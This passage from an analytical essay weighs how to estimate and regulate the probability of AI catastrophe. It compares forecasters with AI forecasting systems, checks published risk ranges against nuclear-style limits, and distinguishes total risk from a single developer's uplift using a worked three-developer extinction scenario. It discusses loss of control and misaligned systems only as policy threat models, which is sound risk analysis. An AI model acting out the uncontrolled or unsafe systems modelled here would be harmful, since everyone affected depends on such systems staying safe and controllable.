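Defenders of these estimates reply that forecasters can demonstrate their accuracy on related questions that have answers within months or years. Performance on such questions is measurable. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance. A year earlier, they had led by about 20 points. The AI systems' improvement is useful because they can forecast far more questions than a panel of people could.

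The contest also gives a reason to be cautious about large surveys. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters to the best ten made the combined forecast worse.

Researchers analysed about a million resolved forecasts from four platforms and found that predicted probabilities generally matched how often events happened, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*. But they also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, where a developer or a government would most want to rely on forecasts.

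The 2022 tournament provides the most direct test of whether short-term forecasting skill is related to estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how much risk people saw by 2100. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as it did, while experts had given 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. So far, forecasters' records don't show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction risk.

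### Ranges and unstated numbers

Another reply is that an uncertain forecaster can give a range. A range carries information, because somebody who says 0.1–10% has rejected both one in a million and 50%. It can also show what to investigate. For example, the 400-fold range in Anthropic's August report shows which steps contribute most to its width. But the spread of a panel's answers is not a margin of error, because if all the members lack the same crucial fact, the true figure may lie outside every range they give.

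Supporters of estimates also argue that people who refuse to give a number still imply one when they act. A government that rejects a $1 billion measure certain to prevent a $1 trillion disaster is acting as though the chance of that disaster were below 0.1%. This is a fair point about decisions, but the rejection implies only an upper limit on the probability, and only if the government cares solely about money.

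Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether such policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The reader also noticed that the essay calls restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, even though Narayanan and Kapoor decline to put a figure on the total.

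### The same objections applied to uplift

The claim about restrictions is a claim about uplift, and most of the essay's objections apply to uplift too. If no past events can show how often people lose control of advanced AI, none can show how often they would lose control without one firm's model. A theory that could predict the difference would have to describe the world both with and without that model.

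Uplift is even harder to score. By 2100, people will know whether a catastrophe has happened, but they can't observe what would have happened if Firm A had held back. Another of the essay's readers pointed out that AI also lacks a natural baseline. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids in a world where nobody tries to deflect them. But AI would not exist without human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. A single firm's uplift has a clearer baseline, but estimating it still requires imagining the world without that firm's action.

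The pessimist and the optimist would disagree about uplift too. If both accepted that a release would raise the total risk by a tenth, the pessimist would calculate an uplift of 2 percentage points from a baseline of 20%, and the optimist 0.1 percentage points from a baseline of 1%. Agreeing on the proportion would be enough to choose the better of two filters, but not to say how much risk the release adds.

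Researchers can estimate uplift more reliably when they can run an experiment, as Hong and colleagues did with novices. But turning the result into a probability still requires a base rate, and nobody has observed one for the worst attacks.

Only the objections about rivals' secret models and safeguards apply mainly to the total probability, and in many cases they matter much less for uplift. Sharing information can reduce this kind of ignorance. A developer that publishes its uplift but declines to estimate the total can reasonably cite its competitors' secrecy. The lack of precedent doesn't justify that choice, because it would be just as good a reason to withhold the uplift.

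## What a rough total can and cannot decide

A rough estimate of the total can still be useful. The driver of a four-metre lorry doesn't need the exact height of a bridge if every estimate puts it below 3.5 metres. Similarly, a government that has set a limit on the probability of catastrophe only needs to know whether the total exceeds it.

Suppose the limit is 1% over ten years, and compare it with three possible ranges for the total (all of these figures are invented):

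- **3% to 40%.** The whole range is above the limit, so the answer is no, even though the top is 13 times the bottom.
- **0.01% to 0.5%.** The whole range is below the limit, so the total meets it, provided the range is right.
- **0.3% to 4%.** The limit falls inside the range, so the estimate doesn't settle the matter.

Whether the range is right matters much more for a low range than for a high one. If a range is low but there is a 5% chance that the forecasters missed something and the true total is 30%, that chance alone adds 0.05 × 30% = 1.5%, which breaks the limit. But if there is a 5% chance that the 3–40% range is wrong and the true total is zero, the bottom of the range falls only to 2.85%. Showing that a small limit has been met therefore takes much more confidence in an estimate than showing that it has been broken.

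When the range straddles the limit, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Neither a developer that must show the risk is below 1% nor a government that must show it is above 1% will be able to do so. More research helps only if it moves one end of the range past the limit. Narrowing 0.3–4% to 0.5–2% would be good science, but it wouldn't change the government's decision because the range would still include 1%.

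A regulator can also impose requirements that don't depend on the estimate. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events. They add that AI's opacity makes it hard to give strong guarantees of this kind.

### Limits that people have proposed

AI companies mostly state their limits in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states the company's risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right danger but are too vague to enforce consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace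 its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at 1 in 10 million per year. He argues that the acceptable chance of human extinction must be lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". If the multiple of 100,000 applies to the limit of 1 in 100 million, he is assuming a risk of about 0.1% a year.

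Russell's starting point is debatable, because it is a thousand times stricter than the American limit on damage to a reactor's core (1 in 10,000 per year). But if he had started from the American figure and kept his other steps, his limit on extinction risk would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year, and a risk of 0.1% a year would still be 100 to 1,000 times too high. His conclusion depends much more on whether 0.1% is even roughly right than on the starting point.

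Published totals suggest that a rough total doesn't need to be very accurate to show that the risk exceeds a limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's 25% chance of extinction within a few decades with experts' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The experts were forecasting the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which is less severe than extinction. But even if only one in a thousand such catastrophes ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would average about 1 in 1.2 million a year, more than 80 times Russell's looser limit. Someone who accepted that limit and the one-in-a-thousand assumption could conclude that the risk is too high without deciding whether Amodei or the experts were right.

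Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that some people who say 10% may mean only that they are very unsure, and that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Being very unsure doesn't help a developer meet a strict limit, because someone who can't rule out 10% can't be confident that the risk is below one in a million.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), British regulation treats a nuclear plant as "unacceptable" if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by it, and "broadly acceptable" if the chance is below 1 in a million. Britain's rules for nuclear waste require the risk to stay below 1 in 100,000 per year, and operators must keep looking for ways to reduce it until it is below 1 in a million. This is a sensible way to treat a risk estimate whose range straddles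 a limit, because unclear evidence isn't enough for full approval.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper on the danger that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, derives a far stricter limit from the waste rules. The rules cap the risk of killing about five people at 1 in a million per year. Killing everyone alive in 2000 would have caused about 1.2 billion times as many deaths, so a proportionate limit is roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. The paper argues that the acceptable risk should be far lower than that, because people are especially averse to the largest disasters. No estimate of AI risk could plausibly show that a developer met this limit, so adopting it would amount to a ban.

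### Comparing the limits with a published range

For ten groups, Anthropic's August range for novel biological weapons works out to a risk of roughly 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 a year. Comparing this range with Russell's limit requires assuming that all of the risk comes from AI. It also requires an assumption about how often such a weapon would cause extinction, because the figures are for a weapon much worse than Covid rather than one that kills everyone.

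| Share of releases that cause extinction | Risk of extinction per year | Compared with 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 million to 1 in 50,000 | Wholly above |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 5 million | Straddles |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 200 billion to 1 in 500 million | Wholly below |

The 400-fold range is the same in every row. Anthropic's report and Russell's limit are about different events, so the result depends on a number that Anthropic didn't estimate.

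Applying the British limits leads to a different conclusion. If the weapon killed 1% of the world's population, the average person's risk of dying from it would be between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 50,000 a year. No risk in that range is "unacceptable" by the British standard, and the lower end is "broadly acceptable". Yet at the upper end there would be a 1 in 500 chance every year of about 80 million deaths. A limit on one person's risk is poorly suited to catastrophes because it doesn't reflect how many people would die together.

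These figures also cover only one threat. A developer that has analysed a few threats can show that the total probability is too high if the probability of catastrophe from any one of them is above the limit. It can't show that the total is low enough, because the threats it hasn't analysed could still bring the total above the limit.

### Which decisions need which figure

A firm deciding whether to release a model needs to know the model's uplift, which is how much the release would add to the total probability of catastrophe. If the total would be 20% with or without the release, the 20% is no reason to hold the model back. The firm can also use uplift to decide whether a safeguard is worth adding.

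A society deciding whether to accept the industry's course needs the total probability of AI catastrophe. No AI catastrophe can happen without AI, so the total is the uplift of all developers taken together, compared with a world in which none of them went ahead. Each firm takes the others' behaviour as given when it calculates its own uplift, but a government, or several acting together, may be able to change every firm's behaviour at once. For that decision, the sum of what each firm could achieve alone can be badly misleading.

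But the total isn't enough to choose a policy. If it is 10%, a law that would reduce it to 1% has a much stronger case than one that would reduce it to 9%. Governments would also have to consider what they would give up. In February, Anthropic said that blocking every use of its models that might contribute to a novel biological weapon could seriously hinder useful research in the life sciences. The company wasn't sure that any way of making this risk very low would be worth what society would lose. A fixed limit ignores such losses unless the people who set it already accounted for them.

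### How a small uplift can accompany a very high total

Some critics think developers shouldn't report uplift alone, because doing so makes dangerous work look reasonable. One of their arguments is that there are only three to ten leading developers, depending on how one counts, so one firm's share of the risk can be only 3 to 10 times smaller than the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

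This works for uplift when the risks are small and independent. If three developers each pose a 0.1% risk, the total is 0.2997%, and removing one developer lowers it by 0.0998 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. A counterexample shows that this fails when the risks are large.

Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then. The first system to reach that level decides the outcome. If it is safe, it prevents the others from doing harm, and if it isn't, everyone dies. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the chance that at least one developer succeeds, multiplied by 90%:

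| Developers | At least one builds the system | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 1 − 0.2² = 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With three developers, the total is about 31 times the uplift of any one of them. If all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89 percentage points. Each could accurately report that it adds 2.9 points, because each assumes that the other two will carry on. A reader who added up the three reports would get 8.6 points, less than a tenth of the total.

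The counterexample shows that the critics' arithmetic fails for uplift, but it strengthens their main complaint, because uplift can be even less informative about the total than they had claimed. Their arithmetic does hold for developers' own risks. Every AI catastrophe involves at least one developer's systems, so these risks must add up to at least the total, and their average can't be less than the total divided by the number of developers. In the example, each developer has a 29.8% chance of being the one whose system kills everyone, which is exactly a third of the total.

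People who work at the more careful companies would object that they mostly claim to reduce risk, as Amodei does, rather than to add only a little. To represent their view in the same example, suppose one of the three developers has a 50% chance of making its system safe, instead of 10%. The total is then 76.1% with that developer and 86.4% without it, so its uplift is minus 10.3 points. The world would be safer because that developer exists, but it would still have a 76% chance of catastrophe. The developer's decision to continue might be defensible, but a government that could stop all three developers would have an overwhelming reason to do so.

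Uplift can also mislead when firms measure it one step at a time. If each new model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk compared with the world just before its release, and ten companies each release six models a year, the yearly increase is about 6 points, though no single release looks serious. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

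### What firms gain or lose by publishing a figure

In the example with three equally careless developers, each firm could truthfully describe its position with 2.9 points, 29.8% or 89.3%. A firm free to choose would have an obvious reason to publish the lowest figure. It could also call the total unknowable, which gives journalists no number to quote and can't turn out to be wrong.

A numerical limit would make the temptation stronger. A firm whose honest range was 0.3–4% could get under a 1% limit by lowering the top of that range, and outsiders might find it hard to prove. A firm that sets its own limit can also change it. Mowshowitz now expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to revise or get round its threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even then, since that is the point of committing in advance.

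Publishing a high figure may carry legal risks. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that recognises a danger, adds safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. A published probability would be clear evidence that the company had foreseen it. This is a stronger reason for a company to withhold an estimate of its own risk than an estimate of the total, because other companies might be responsible for most of a high total.

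Other incentives favour candour. Companies known for safety may find it easier to win customers and recruit staff, as Williams and colleagues note. A company selling shares has reason to disclose its risks, because investors may sue if it leaves out something important. Publishing a high estimate of the danger can also advertise how powerful the technology is.

Anthropic has not always reported the lowest risk it could. In August, it chose a higher misalignment rating than it thought its arguments required, and it disclosed the gap in its filters. Mowshowitz, who was initially sceptical of the reports, now praises the company for disclosing alarming facts when it didn't have to, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst. But moving from "very low" to "low" does a company less harm than moving from 0.1% to 1% would, so this candour is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave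 if it had to publish numbers.

Outsiders can produce a total without the firms' cooperation. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast the probability of catastrophes and update their answers as events unfold. The dashboard doesn't rely on any company's published estimate, but the models come from the industry whose risks they assess. Their forecasts also leave out whatever the companies haven't made public. The gap in Anthropic's filters, for example, wasn't public until August.

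Outsiders can at least check whether firms' figures are consistent with a total. If ten developers each put their own risk at no more than 0.1%, and no other developer's systems could cause a catastrophe, the total can't exceed 1%, however much their risks overlap. Anyone who believes the total is more than 10% must then think at least one of the ten has understated its risk. This check requires figures for the same event and period, which current reports don't provide. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which CBS News reported, presumably covers future systems, while his employer's "low" rating for misalignment covers only the models it had in July 2026, so both could be correct.
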